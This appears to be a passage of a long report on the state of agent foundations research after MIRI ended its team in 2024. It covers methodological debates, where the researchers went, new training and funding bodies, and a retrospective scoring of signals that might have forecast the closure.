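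This is one researcher's impression, and nobody has run the comparison that would test it. It is plausible for this subject in particular because theorists rely on one another to notice bad assumptions, and under secrecy fewer people can do so. If Demski is right, the nondisclosure rule thinned the public record both by hiding results and by causing researchers to produce fewer of them.

### Is a thin record a sign of failure?

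How to interpret a short list of results depends on how quickly the field should produce them and whether they can be checked at all. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) set off a long argument about this. Its subtitle describes the field as "not really math, not really science". Researchers in the field want to understand agents in the real world, but they work almost entirely with mathematics. Altair spends his time reading mathematics books, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would help.

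One of Altair's reasons is that the powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, and building one to study would be far too dangerous. He thinks current AI models do not show the behaviour in question. He also believes researchers already have the information they need. They know the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, but they do not understand its consequences. Chemistry was different, because everyday experience of matter fits too many possible laws. Altair expects agency to resemble computation. Alan Turing worked out the central theory of computation in 1936, and as far as Altair knows, Turing did not get stuck on anything that an experiment could have resolved.

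The highest-rated comment, from an anonymous reader, attacked the comparison. The reader argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. Computation may be an unusually lucky case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and the reader saw no reason to assume that agency is another. Humans and current AI models are also available to study, and both act like agents in some ways and not in others. The reader asked why anyone should trust a theory about the first really dangerous AI if it can't help explain either of them.

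Altair had presented Turing as someone trying to build better computers. Other commenters pointed out that Turing devised his theory to settle a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide the truth of any logical statement, and did his practical work on computers later. This correction supports Altair's claim that theory can come before experiment. But it makes Turing a weaker model for agent foundations, because his theory became useful for engineering without being designed for it, while agent foundations has to produce something useful on purpose.

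A commenter called aysja defended the method with a list of other ideas that began in thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity, information theory and several of Galileo's concepts. The commenter added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that the few great conceptual successes may be valuable enough to justify many failures. The anonymous reader answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them and discarded others that failed. Both accept that theory can come first, but they disagree about how long it can go untested.

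Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have criticised for describing energies far beyond any experiment. In his view, agent foundations is similarly beyond experiment because it studies idealised superintelligent systems, and it uses humans and existing AI only as examples for its models to fit. Early computer scientists, by contrast, could expect to build computers one day and test their theories.

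Altair replied that this was a misconception. He wants a theory of agency in general, one that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". This is a bigger concession than it seems, because his post had ruled out useful experiments on existing models. He wrote elsewhere in the thread that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He does not have a theory yet, but said he will look for concrete ways to apply one when he does. Showell asked to see such predictions and said he had doubts because the field had persistently failed to make any.

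Cole Wyeth offered one. Solomonoff induction is an idealised prediction method that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Wyeth had predicted that language models would be reasonably good at predicting data of this kind from examples in their prompts, without extra training, and reported that they apparently are. He called the link to theory "very loose" and was working on a better example. His case shows that ideas from this area can lead to a claim that an experiment could refute. It is not evidence for results about trust or self-modification, which nobody in the thread proposed a way to test.

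Mateusz Bagiński, another commenter, thought that nobody yet knows what kind of theory agency needs. It might be like computation, or it might be like the study of complex systems, where researchers often notice a regularity first and explain it afterwards. Biologists, for example, observed that an animal's metabolism rises with its size in a regular way long before anyone derived the pattern from the networks that carry nutrients through the body. If agency is like that, theorists who avoid experiments miss the observations they need to work out what to explain.

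The disagreement affects how to interpret a long publication record as well as a gap in publishing. On Altair's account, several quiet years are normal, because most of the work comes before the first theorem and is discarded. On his critics' account, even hundreds of articles would not show progress, because researchers can prove many theorems about a definition that fits nothing real. Neither side should put much weight on the 988 articles in the 2022 cluster.

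Altair's defence has a time limit. In August 2025 he had been working on these questions for a little over three years, and he would not have been surprised to need a few more. MIRI pursued its agenda for eleven years, which is long enough for a sponsor to lose patience but short compared with the time it took to develop the theories both sides cited.

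## Where the researchers went after 2024

MIRI said in June 2024 that the members of its agent foundations team would carry on as independent researchers. Some of them did, and at least one stopped working on agent foundations. Several of the groups that now do this kind of theoretical work were new or did not yet exist when the team closed.

### The team and its associates

Abram Demski had neither a job nor a grant in the summer of 2024. *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026) reports that in 2025 he found funding for that year and 2026, and in January 2026 he was seeking funding for 2027. He still works on the same subject. In spring 2025 he led four people in a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers join a researcher's work, and the weekly meetings continued afterwards. Two of the four, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his co-authors on *Understanding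 Trust*.

Demski already had a draft of that paper in 2024, so it is weak evidence that the work continued after MIRI. His next paper, *Communication & Trust*, is better evidence. The earlier paper treats self-modification as a separate class of action, with effects that the agent knows for certain. In the later one, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. It brings the mathematics closer to the original problem, because a machine that is part of the world can damage itself while doing something else.

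Sam Eisenstat has developed a new theory, condensation, of how to organise a description of the world into conceptual parts. In *Condensation* (2025), Demski contrasts it with Claude Shannon's information theory, which concerns how to encode information when all of it must be encoded, and compares it to John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Both Eisenstat's and Wentworth's theories are meant to determine when a reasoner should posit a latent variable, something not directly observed that explains what is observed, as a disease explains symptoms. Demski now places most of his hope for good definitions of agency and corrigibility in condensation. *Research directions in condensation* lists posts about the theory by Demski, by Gillen and Chiang, and by Kirchner, so at least four people besides Eisenstat have taken it up. Gillen is probably Jeremy Gillen, one of the recruits who left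 MIRI before the team did.

It is unclear what Scott Garrabrant has done since *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer and colleagues, 2024). The paper offers an alternative to the usual diagrams of cause and effect, which work badly when one variable is completely determined by others, as the temperature of a gas is by the motion of its molecules. Its list of contributions shows that the work had spread beyond Garrabrant. He conceived the framework and found the first proof of its main theorem, Eisenstat developed precursor ideas, Matthias Mayer recast the theory and found a more elegant proof, and Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper.

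After seven years at MIRI, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen decided that he was not smart enough to solve alignment, and he doubts that anybody is, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*. He left and co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) describes as an effort to advance human germline engineering (changes to genes that children inherit). Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded much the same about present-day humans before they ended the team, so he may have left more because of the reasoning behind that decision than because he lost a salary.

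Vanessa Kosoy was never as dependent on MIRI. In mid-2024 the infra-Bayesian work was separating from ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit (ALTER, 2024). It is now done at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which consists of Kosoy and Alex Appel. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy wrote that CORAL had spent about $400,000 over the previous year, funded by five sources including MIRI. She was trying to hire a third researcher, but the funding appeal raised nothing.

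One person, Gretta Duleba, moved the other way. She was MIRI's communications manager, and the newsletter that announced the team's departure opened with an item about her explaining the institute's new strategy. She left MIRI early in 2026 and now works full time with Wentworth on natural abstractions. In *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, she writes that MIRI never stopped doing technical alignment research, though it is a much smaller part of what the institute does.

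| Person | Post before June 2024 | Post now | Still in the subject? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | MIRI's team | Independent from July 2024, later post unknown | Yes in December 2024 | *MIRI updates*, Garrabrant and colleagues |
| Abram Demski | MIRI's team | Independent, with grants for 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Demski |
| Sam Eisenstat | MIRI's team | Own research programme | Yes | *Condensation* |
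| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | MIRI researcher | Berkeley Genomics Project | **No, left** | Benson-Tilsen |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Infra-Bayesian research, with ties to ALTER | Research lead at CORAL, doctoral student at the Technion | Yes | Kosoy |
| Alex Appel | Infra-Bayesian research with Kosoy | CORAL | Yes | Kosoy |
| Gretta Duleba | MIRI communications manager | Independent | **Joined in 2026** | Duleba |

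The table probably overstates how many people stayed in research, because those who keep publishing are easy to find, while someone who quietly took a programming job would leave no trace.

### AFFINE, from employer to school

In 2024, one supporter spent weeks trying to arrange fiscal sponsorship for the old team and advising the researchers on how to form a new organisation. The researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, and the supporter came to think that they should not force agreement. An umbrella body that hosted individual researchers seemed enough to begin with.

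AFFINE tried to raise money for the researchers as an umbrella organization, but its grant applications brought in little, and they kept applying individually. Part of the problem may be inherent to this kind of organization. Funders of theory mostly judge people, so a researcher with a strong record does better applying alone, which leaves the organization to raise money for the rest. Eisenstat's separate award in 2025 was more than twice the total of AFFINE's two awards.

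In 2026 AFFINE became a school. With money from a private funder, it ran a month-long seminar from late April in a chateau in the Czech countryside, with thirty participants and nineteen mentors, including Demski and Kosoy. Benson-Tilsen left the subject, but two people he mentored in 2024 have stayed in it. Mateusz Bagiński created AFFINE, and its call for applications listed Rapoport as a mentor.

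Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) sets out a plan to develop people who could understand the problem, explain it to governments and later start organisations. The organisers thought it very likely that nobody would produce a promising result. Johannes Mayer, who later served as a mentor, objected in the comments that the plan contained no model of how to teach alignment research. In his experience, learners turn to linear algebra because they can see how to proceed, while the actual problem offers no obvious next step. Bagiński agreed that this was a danger, but answered that participants first have to learn which lines of thought fail and why, and that he did not expect most of them to acquire the research skills.

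One participant describes a compulsory meeting halfway through the programme, at which the organisers told everyone to stop because too much effort was going into presentable output. *AFFINE: a retrospective* reports the same problem: participants did not believe that nobody would judge them on results. The organisers eventually solved this by telling them outright that they were there for ambitious theory that would not pay off within a month. Because mentors were scarce, participants used an app to offer to explain topics to one another, and most of the learning happened that way.

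A month after the seminar, participants rated how likely they were to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10. That score measures enjoyment and perhaps usefulness among people who had chosen to come. Some of them wanted careers in governance or communication, which the organisers first saw as a flaw and then as a benefit. A better test will be how many are doing theory in a year or two, but the longer fellowship that might keep them in theory still lacked funding. The organisers aim to run a second seminar around the turn of the year and eventually to create a hub that would support research organisations and provide the kind of home that the MIRI researchers needed in 2024.

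### Conferences and small groups

Most of the other activity runs through Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. It held its first conference in the summer of 2024, as MIRI's team was dissolving. Iliad's *Announcing ILIADIII* announces a conference planned for 150 to 200 people in Berkeley in August 2026, covering agent foundations alongside debate, causal models and the mathematics of neural networks. A smaller series of meetings covers only agency. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes the third, planned for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March.

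Iliad also runs the Intensive, a course of three or four weeks in technical alignment, and lists agent foundations on the syllabus between interpretability and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). Iliad's *Fall 2026 Programs* says the later courses will select applicants by "estimated mathematical strength", which is close to the recruitment policy that Wentworth wanted. Iliad then added three fellowship cohorts before the end of the year because "Timelines are short" (Iliad, 2026). MIRI's leaders had closed a theory team on the same premise. Whether short timelines are a reason to hurry or to stop depends on how quickly newcomers can contribute.

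Dovetail, which Alex Altair leads with Alfred Harwood, is devoted to agent foundations. A grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of speculative research, let it take on roughly four to six more people in 2025, at first for ten weeks and in some cases for up to a year. One fellow has been trying to work out which agents must contain a model of their world. Dovetail was recruiting again in spring 2026, when the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated the group's notice to students.

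Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) brings researchers from other sciences into alignment research. It offered a six-week residency with Iliad for mathematicians and physicists at doctoral level or above. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* advertises stipends of $6,000 to $15,000. PrincInt is also the fiscal sponsor of AIXI Labs, a new theory group. MIRI refused to provide fiscal sponsorship for its own team.

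AIXI, the group's namesake, is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. It predicts the future by Solomonoff induction and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI Labs studies how variants of this agent go wrong and what restrictions would make them safe, and hopes to apply the best ideas to agents built on language models. A commenter doubted that the ideas will carry over, arguing that AIXI treats reward as a quantity to maximise, while developers use rewards as signals of what they want and choose training methods partly because those signals work.

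| Body | Activity in 2026 | People | How much is agent foundations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations conference | Third meeting, March | About 35 planned | All, in the broad sense |
| ILIAD conference | Third meeting, August | 150–200 planned | One topic of several |
| Iliad courses and fellowships | Through December | Several cohorts | One topic of several |
| AFFINE | Seminar, April to May | 30 participants | Part of a wider programme |
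| Dovetail | New fellowship round | 2 leaders, about 4–6 others | All, in the broad sense |
| AIXI Labs | Hiring | 3 core staff, 4 fellows | Mostly, in the broad sense |
| CORAL | Papers on learning theory | 2 | All, in the broad sense |
| PrincInt | Fellowships, fiscal sponsorship | Total unknown | A small part |

No organisation in the table exists to pursue MIRI's agenda. That agenda survives in the work of individuals, above all Demski's on trust.

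People in the new groups also feel the pull that Wentworth described. Cole Wyeth, who founded AIXI Labs, writes in a footnote to its announcement that he increasingly expects short timelines and is turning from "curiosity-driven agent foundations" to more direct safety work. One reason he gives is that his earlier view of the limits of language models led him to wrong predictions. Wyeth had money and a job when he made this change, which suggests that beliefs about timelines can draw people away from agent foundations even when no institution closes.

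### What three researchers proposed in 2023

Some of this follows a plan older than the closure. In November 2023, seven months before the team left MIRI, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) discussed how to strengthen the field in *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, taking its value for granted. They used a broad definition of the field and wanted to broaden it further. Nora Ammann argued that every science leaves out some detail, and that nobody knows in advance which details of agency are safe to leave out, so several approaches should work on the same questions and compare results. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel wanted many specific bets on small groups with deep expertise, whose progress is often invisible from outside. He added that many who claim such expertise are wasting their time. A funder who accepts both points will find it hard to tell the good groups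 from the bad ones.

Matt MacDermott suggested a "Reverse MATS", in which junior people who knew the alignment literature but lacked mentors would assist senior academics who had relevant skills but knew nothing about alignment. The junior partner could warn of well-known mistakes, such as assuming that a trained system will adopt the goal it was trained on. Ammann preferred workshops and personal contacts. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that ideas, not money, win academics over, and that they have to see that their own methods fit the problem. The PIBBSS and Iliad residency serves the same purpose, though there the visiting academics receive the mentoring.

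The other proposals fared better. One was for workshops and conferences, and two series now exist. Another was for a course on agent foundations in the broad sense, and newcomers can get something like it from Iliad or AFFINE as part of a wider curriculum. Gietelink Oldenziel wondered whether the name "agent foundations" was "cursed" and relayed alternatives such as "mathematical alignment" and "Agent Mechanics". Iliad calls its whole area applied mathematics for alignment and keeps the old name for the small conference.

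MacDermott cited Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who brought singular learning theory to alignment, as an academic who had been approached successfully. Timaeus, which later shared in the $160 million grant, bases its work on that theory. Recruiting established scientists therefore worked very well, but it benefited the study of neural networks rather than agent foundations. In June 2026, people from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team founded another nonprofit, Sequent, to pursue neglected ways of gaining confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Theory is attracting institutions again, but agent foundations is a minor part of their work.

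### When AI can prove the theorems

By June 2026 an OpenAI model had solved an open Erdős problem, which had no known answer to look up. The view in a March 2026 LessWrong post that AI models help researchers mainly by finding things somebody already knows is therefore too modest.

Theorists of agency have noticed the change in their own work. *AFFINE: a retrospective* quotes Demski as finding Claude 4.8 "over some sort of tipping point", in that he could now keep going and keep making progress. The retrospective still predicts that people who understand the problem will become the bottleneck. It argues that AI improves fastest where a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones, and that it is hard to judge intellectual work you could not do yourself. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof about trust between agents, but not whether the proof uses the right definition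 of trust.

How much faster proofs help depends on how much of the work consists of proving. If theorists spend a fraction *p* of their time on proofs and AI makes that part *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

If proofs are instant, this becomes 1/(1 − *p*). The table applies it to the hypothetical 15-year project from the deadline argument, using the same simple model of when AGI arrives.

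| Time spent on proofs | Years needed with instant proofs | Chance of finishing first, median 9 years to AGI | Median 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 10.5 | 45% | 23% |
| 70% | 4.5 | 71% | 54% |

The progress that makes proofs faster may also bring AGI closer. If it cuts the median time to AGI from nine years to five, theorists who spend 30% of their time on proofs have a 23% chance, down from 31% without any help. Those who spend 70% of their time on proofs have a much better chance than they did without help.

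For the work on trust, the lower figure looks more realistic. The simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* has a proof of a few lines, and its weakness is its assumptions. *Communication & Trust* improved on it by changing them. Garrabrant's framework had a proof early on, and Mayer contributed partly by putting the ideas in a better form. Kosoy's programme probably gains more, because much of it involves proving how quickly a well-defined learner can learn. A model that does such proofs might partly make up for the third researcher she could not afford.

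Theorists work on definitions and proofs together. A theorist tries a definition, works out what follows, finds an absurd consequence and tries another. If working out the consequences takes an afternoon instead of two months, the theorist can reject many more bad definitions in a year. Much of the time that seems to go into finding the right concept may therefore go into proofs, which AI would speed up. The theorist would still have to recognise when a consequence is absurd or a theorem has assumed away the problem. Finding the right definition was the main bottleneck for MIRI's agenda, and faster proofs would ease it but not remove it.

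### By count and by share

Work on MIRI's agenda has scattered, and some of it has been lost. Of the four former MIRI researchers in the table of careers, two are clearly still working on it, one has stopped, and one is hard to classify. They still build on each other's ideas, but nobody employs them as a group.

The number of researchers in agent foundations, in the broad sense, has probably held steady or risen a little since 2024. Twelve people have identifiable continuing roles: Demski, Eisenstat, Kosoy, Appel, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, Duleba, the two leaders of Dovetail, and the core team of AIXI Labs, listed on AcademicJobsOnline as Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. Dovetail's fellows bring the number to about 16 to 18, and there are certainly others. At least seven of the twelve were already doing such work before MIRI's team closed, so a new organisation does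 not always mean new researchers. "Partial recovery" describes the places to meet and learn better than it describes the number of researchers.

The share of alignment researchers working on agent foundations has almost certainly continued to fall. Even among conferences for mathematically minded alignment researchers, the one on agency was planned for about a fifth as many people as the general one. At MATS, Demski was one of a hundred mentors in summer 2026. Permanent posts remain the scarcest. AIXI Labs has been advertising one, at £120,000 to £160,000 a year, to design and run experiments.

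## Whether the falling indicators predicted the contraction

Agent foundations lost its main employer in June 2024 but probably few of its researchers. A forecaster in 2020 would have had to predict two separate things, the end of one team and a smaller place for the subject in a growing field. Before the autumn of 2023, outsiders could see no strong reason to expect the team to close within a year or two. Better evidence came after that, mostly from the people who would make the decision.

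### Scoring the signals against the team's departure

This section dates the contraction to June 30, 2024. It is sometimes hard to determine when outsiders could first have noticed a signal. *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) listed four agent foundations mentors on October 8, 2022. That was the peak, but nobody could know this until a later list was shorter. MIRI's newsletter last appeared in July 2022. Because one missing issue means little, the table counts a gap only after three missed months.

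| Signal | Publicly visible | Direction | Lead time (months) | Innocent explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's reservations about the agenda | 2016 | Down | 90 or more | Reviewers had little time to learn the subject | False alarm for years |
| MIRI calls the 2017 directions largely failed | December 21, 2020 | Down | 42 | It concerned another programme | Weak |
| MIRI's record donations | May 2021 | Up | 37 | High cryptocurrency prices | Pointed the wrong way |
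| Newsletter gap | End of October 2022 | Down | 20 | Newsletters were a low priority | Too vague |
| Fewer agent foundations mentors at MATS | Mid-2023 | Down | About 12 | Small numbers and personal choices | Weak |
| Hebbar's group ends at MIRI | Early October 2023 | Down | Almost 9 | A trial with new recruits | Fair warning |
| Technical research loses top priority | October 2023 | Down | 8 to 9 | Existing programmes would continue | Good warning |
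| New strategy in full | January 5, 2024 | Down | 6 | The research team would expand | Good, but mostly a repeat |
| Newsletter returns | April 12, 2024 | Up | 2.5 | More communications staff | Pointed the wrong way |
| MIRI announces the departure | June 2024 | Down | Less than 1 | None | Announcement |

The December 2020 statement's long lead time is weak evidence of foresight, because a warning with no deadline can easily come true by chance. If a small research team has a one in five chance of closing in any year, whatever the signals, the chance that it closes within 42 months is 1 − 0.8^3.5, or about 54%. Someone with no insight who raised the alarm in 2020 would then more likely than not have been right within that time. A prediction of closure within twelve months, renewed each December, would have been wrong when made in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and right when made in 2023.

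MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) also contained some encouragement for the team. It listed several possible futures for the institute, including becoming a home for diverse approaches to alignment, where a small theory group would have fitted well.

It is hard to tell whether the newsletter gap predicted the contraction, because organisations go quiet for many reasons. Late in 2024 a forum user called Roko asked what MIRI was doing, and a member of its communications team answered that the year had looked quiet from outside largely because MIRI was busy changing direction. MIRI was building new teams at the time, so an organisation can go quiet while one part of it grows and another shrinks.

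The end of Vivek Hebbar's group deserves more attention than it got. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a small team that began in September 2022 with Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa, and later took on recruits from MATS. Nate Soares mentored them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Kwa went part time in March 2023 and left that September. The group did related work at the same institute, under one of the same two sponsors, and ended about nine months before the longer-serving team left. A careful outsider could have taken its end as a sign that the longer-serving team might also leave. But the group was new and its members were junior, and institutions often end such trials while keeping their established researchers.

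The innocent explanation for the January 2024 strategy was partly true. MIRI had said it would expand its research team, and by April it was doing so. The new team then consisted of Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, and MIRI wanted five to eight people on it by the end of the year. But this team worked on the technical side of AI regulation, and MIRI did not keep its agent foundations team, so a reader who took "research" to include agent foundations would have been wrongly reassured.

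Income was the worst predictor of this closure and at best a lagging indicator. The clearest sign of scarce money came long after the agent foundations researchers had left, when MIRI's late-2025 fundraiser brought in just over $1.8 million of the $6 million it sought, according to *MIRI updates*.

### When a warning is really an announcement

The June 2024 notice announced a decision, like a closing date in a shop window, so it should not be credited as an accurate forecast. One way to tell an announcement from a forecast is to ask whether the same words would mean as much from somebody with no power over the outcome. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky could end the team once they thought agent foundations would take too long. An outside mathematician who thought the same would only have been offering an opinion.

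The October 2023 statement announced MIRI's priorities late, and MIRI admitted to being "somewhat overdue" in telling the public. It was still a real warning about the agent foundations team, because the leaders had not said what would happen to the team and may not have known.

If the decision process that took up so much of Abram Demski's research time in 2024 began that year, MIRI had not yet made the decision when Malo Bourgon wrote in January that alignment programmes would continue, so readers could not have inferred it from his post. By April the leaders were probably weighing the team's future, yet MIRI repeated in its newsletter that it was supporting technical research. The statement was true but gave no hint that the team's future was in question.

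Outsiders had one useful description of how the sponsors thought. Some time after Yudkowsky published his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, a MIRI employee explained that the institute applied two standards to alignment research. It would reorganise itself around an idea that offered significant hope, and it would fund, at MIRI or elsewhere, an idea that offered only a little hope and lacked other funding. Nothing met the higher standard at the time. The agent foundations team was therefore safe as long as it met the lower one, which depended on how much hope two people had left, and no public indicator measured that.

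An uncertain signal nine months ahead could have been more useful to the researchers than a certain one a few weeks ahead. Given a one in three chance of losing his job, Demski could have begun applying for grants in October 2023, and he would have wasted little effort if he had kept the job.

### Scoring them against the fall in share

The fall in share has no obvious date, but the mentor lists from MATS, a training programme, give a rough one. By the strict count, the share of mentors working on agent foundations fell from 13% in summer 2023 to 4% the next winter. Any threshold between 5% and 12% therefore gives the same date, and the next table uses January 2024. This date is only a convenient approximation, because MATS is one programme and its share can change when one person takes a summer off.

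| Signal | Verdict for the team's departure | Lead over the fall in share | Verdict for the fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's reservations | False alarm for years | 7 years or more | **Plausible early warning** |
| December 2020 statement | Weak | 36 months | Weak |
| Record donations | Pointed the wrong way | 32 months | **Irrelevant** |
| Newsletter gap | Too vague | 14 months | Too vague |
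| Fewer mentors | Weak | None | **Part of the event** |
| Hebbar's group ends | Fair warning | 3 months | **Too late to help** |
| October 2023 announcement | Good warning | 3 months | **Too late to help** |
| January 2024 strategy | Good, but mostly a repeat | None | **Coincident** |
| Team's departure | The event itself | 5 months after | **Lagging** |

The verdict changes most for Open Philanthropy's 2016 review, which was a poor guide to MIRI's future. A year later Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support, and the team survived for most of another seven years. But when the largest funder in a young field thinks other research has more potential, new money is likely to go mostly to other subjects, and new people are likely to follow it. The review was therefore a reason to expect agent foundations' share to fall, even if nobody working on it lost a job.

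MIRI's donations become irrelevant for a similar reason. They show what one employer could afford, but the share also depends on how fast everyone else is hiring. Most of the signals in the table have this defect because they concern MIRI, which had little control over the growth of interpretability or model testing. Counting new mentors and grants in those fields would have been a better way to forecast the share. The same approach suggests that the share will keep falling, because Manifund describes the number of researchers, the number of projects and the funding in AI safety as "growing massively in 2026".

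### How many separate signals were there?

Several rows of the scorecard come from the same source, MIRI, which reported two pieces of news in five messages. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) repeated the news about the 2017 directions nine days after the original statement. MIRI published its change of priorities in October 2023, explained it at length in January 2024 and summarised it in April.

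The fall in mentors is only partly independent evidence, even though a separate organisation compiled the lists. Three of the four mentors from winter 2022–23 were missing a year later, and two of those three, Soares and Hebbar, were from MIRI. Soares was also one of the team's sponsors, and he mentored Hebbar's group at MIRI. Someone who already knew that Soares had lost hope in technical research would have learned little from his absence at MATS.

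Excluding the two MIRI mentors, the count falls from two, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, to Kosoy alone. Wentworth was still working on natural abstractions in 2026, so his absence did not mean that he had left the subject. The fall also depends on where the comparison begins, since the count for winter 2023–24 was the same as in the list that MATS published in April 2022.

The scorecard's downward signals therefore come from perhaps three sources. Most stem from the confidence of MIRI's leaders, and the rest from Open Philanthropy's separate judgement in 2016 and Wentworth's choice about mentoring. The newsletter gap probably also stems from the leaders' confidence, because MIRI was between plans when it stopped writing.

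### What repeated evidence is worth

Bayes' theorem also shows why independence matters. Suppose that 20% of research agendas like this one contract within some period, and that a certain signal appears in 80% of those that contract and 40% of those that survive. All three figures are illustrative. After someone sees the signal, the probability of contraction is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 33%

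Several signals are easier to combine using odds. A 20% probability is odds of 1 to 4, and each independent signal of this strength doubles the odds, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

| Evidence | Odds of contraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One signal | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The same signal, repeated | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| One signal and a partial duplicate | 3 to 5 | 38% |
| Two independent signals | 1 to 1 | 50% |
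| One signal present, an independent one absent | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Five signals, all treated as independent | 8 to 1 | 89% |

The partial duplicate is a second signal that usually accompanies the first whether or not the agenda contracts. In the table it follows the first in 90% of contracting agendas and 75% of surviving ones, so it multiplies the odds of contraction by only 1.2. Soares's absence from MATS may belong in this row. The last row shows the mistake MIRI's subscriber could have made by counting five messages as separate signals and becoming 89% sure of a contraction. Counting only the two pieces of news gives 50%, which is still too high because the December 2020 news was about different research.

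MIRI's record donations should have moved the forecast very little. A forecaster who expects income to fall before most closures should worry less about a typical team when its donations reach a record. But MIRI could run for years on its reserves, so its income was almost as likely to look healthy before a closure as before several more years of work, and the right multiplier was close to 1.

Nobody has measured the real percentages. To replace the 80% with a measured figure, someone would have to collect research agendas that contracted and check how many showed the signal beforehand. Replacing the 40% would take the same check on agendas that survived, which are harder to collect because people rarely write about declines that didn't happen.

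### Two other teams

The newsletter in which MIRI announced the departure also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team and that Paul Christiano had become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Christiano had earlier founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on alignment theory.

OpenAI launched Superalignment in 2023 to solve the alignment problem in four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, co-led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into the plan. On a scorecard like MIRI's, the team would have looked healthy for most of that time because it was new, it had a public goal and a senior sponsor, and its leaders had not announced any loss of faith in the research. Leike said only afterwards that the team had struggled to get the computing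 power it needed, so outsiders could not have used that as a warning.

In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) reports an earlier sign identified by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had worked on governance at the company. In November 2023, the board fired Sam Altman as chief executive and soon rehired him. Three board members who cared about the safety of advanced AI then lost their seats. "There was no turning back after that," Kokotajlo said. This would give a lead time of six months, but he identified the sign only in hindsight, and most people at the time were following a fight over who ran the company.

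The subject also lost more people through the closure at OpenAI than through the one at MIRI. By Kokotajlo's count, about 30 OpenAI employees had worked on the safety of future AGI systems, and by August 2024 about 16 remained. He thought those who left had been "sort of individually giving up". Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar work. MIRI ended its team, but most of the researchers whose later careers are known carried on in the subject.

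ARC, by contrast, was still operating in 2026, even though its earlier situation had been a reasonable warning by the scorecard's standards. It was small, its work was hard for outsiders to judge, and its founder went into government about two months before MIRI's team left. That year, MATS listed it as one of the groups taking trainees for the autumn, to work in its Berkeley offices.

ARC is an imperfect match because it studies mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, so its work is closer to the systems that companies build. Its theory may also have been safer from cuts because the organisation exists to do it, whereas theorists and safety researchers at MIRI and OpenAI depended on leaders who gave other work higher priority.

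A rule that predicted closure for teams that showed signs of decline and survival for the rest would have been right about MIRI's team and wrong about the other two. Three hand-picked cases cannot establish that the rule is right only a third of the time, but they make it hard to believe that it works well.

### What people forecast at the time

Very few people wrote down forecasts that can be scored. Two old questions on a forecasting site came close. One was whether the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, will have given up on "friendly AI", its early term for aligned AI, and turned to fail-safe mechanisms by 2030. The probability stood at 31%, based on ten forecasts. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt and an "off switch" for AI development, so a generous judge might already say this has happened, though the institute still does a little alignment research. The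 other was whether Yudkowsky would have given up building friendly AI by 2020, with a probability of 7%. He ended that year looking for better plans, so the low figure was about right.

Interest in forecasting closures grew after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, along with the Future Fund, a grantmaker that many charities and researchers depended on. A forum post, *Should we have Metaculus questions for when each major EA*, proposed a public forecasting question for each large organisation in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. As far as its author could tell, nobody had asked when the Future Fund would dissolve. Even if someone had asked such a question about MIRI, it would not have covered what happened to the agent foundations team, because MIRI itself did not dissolve.

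A question about budgets has the same weakness. On the play-money market *How did MIRI allocate funding*, traders put research at 69% of MIRI's spending in 2023 and outreach at 22%. MIRI could replace one kind of research with another, as it did the next year, and still match those figures.

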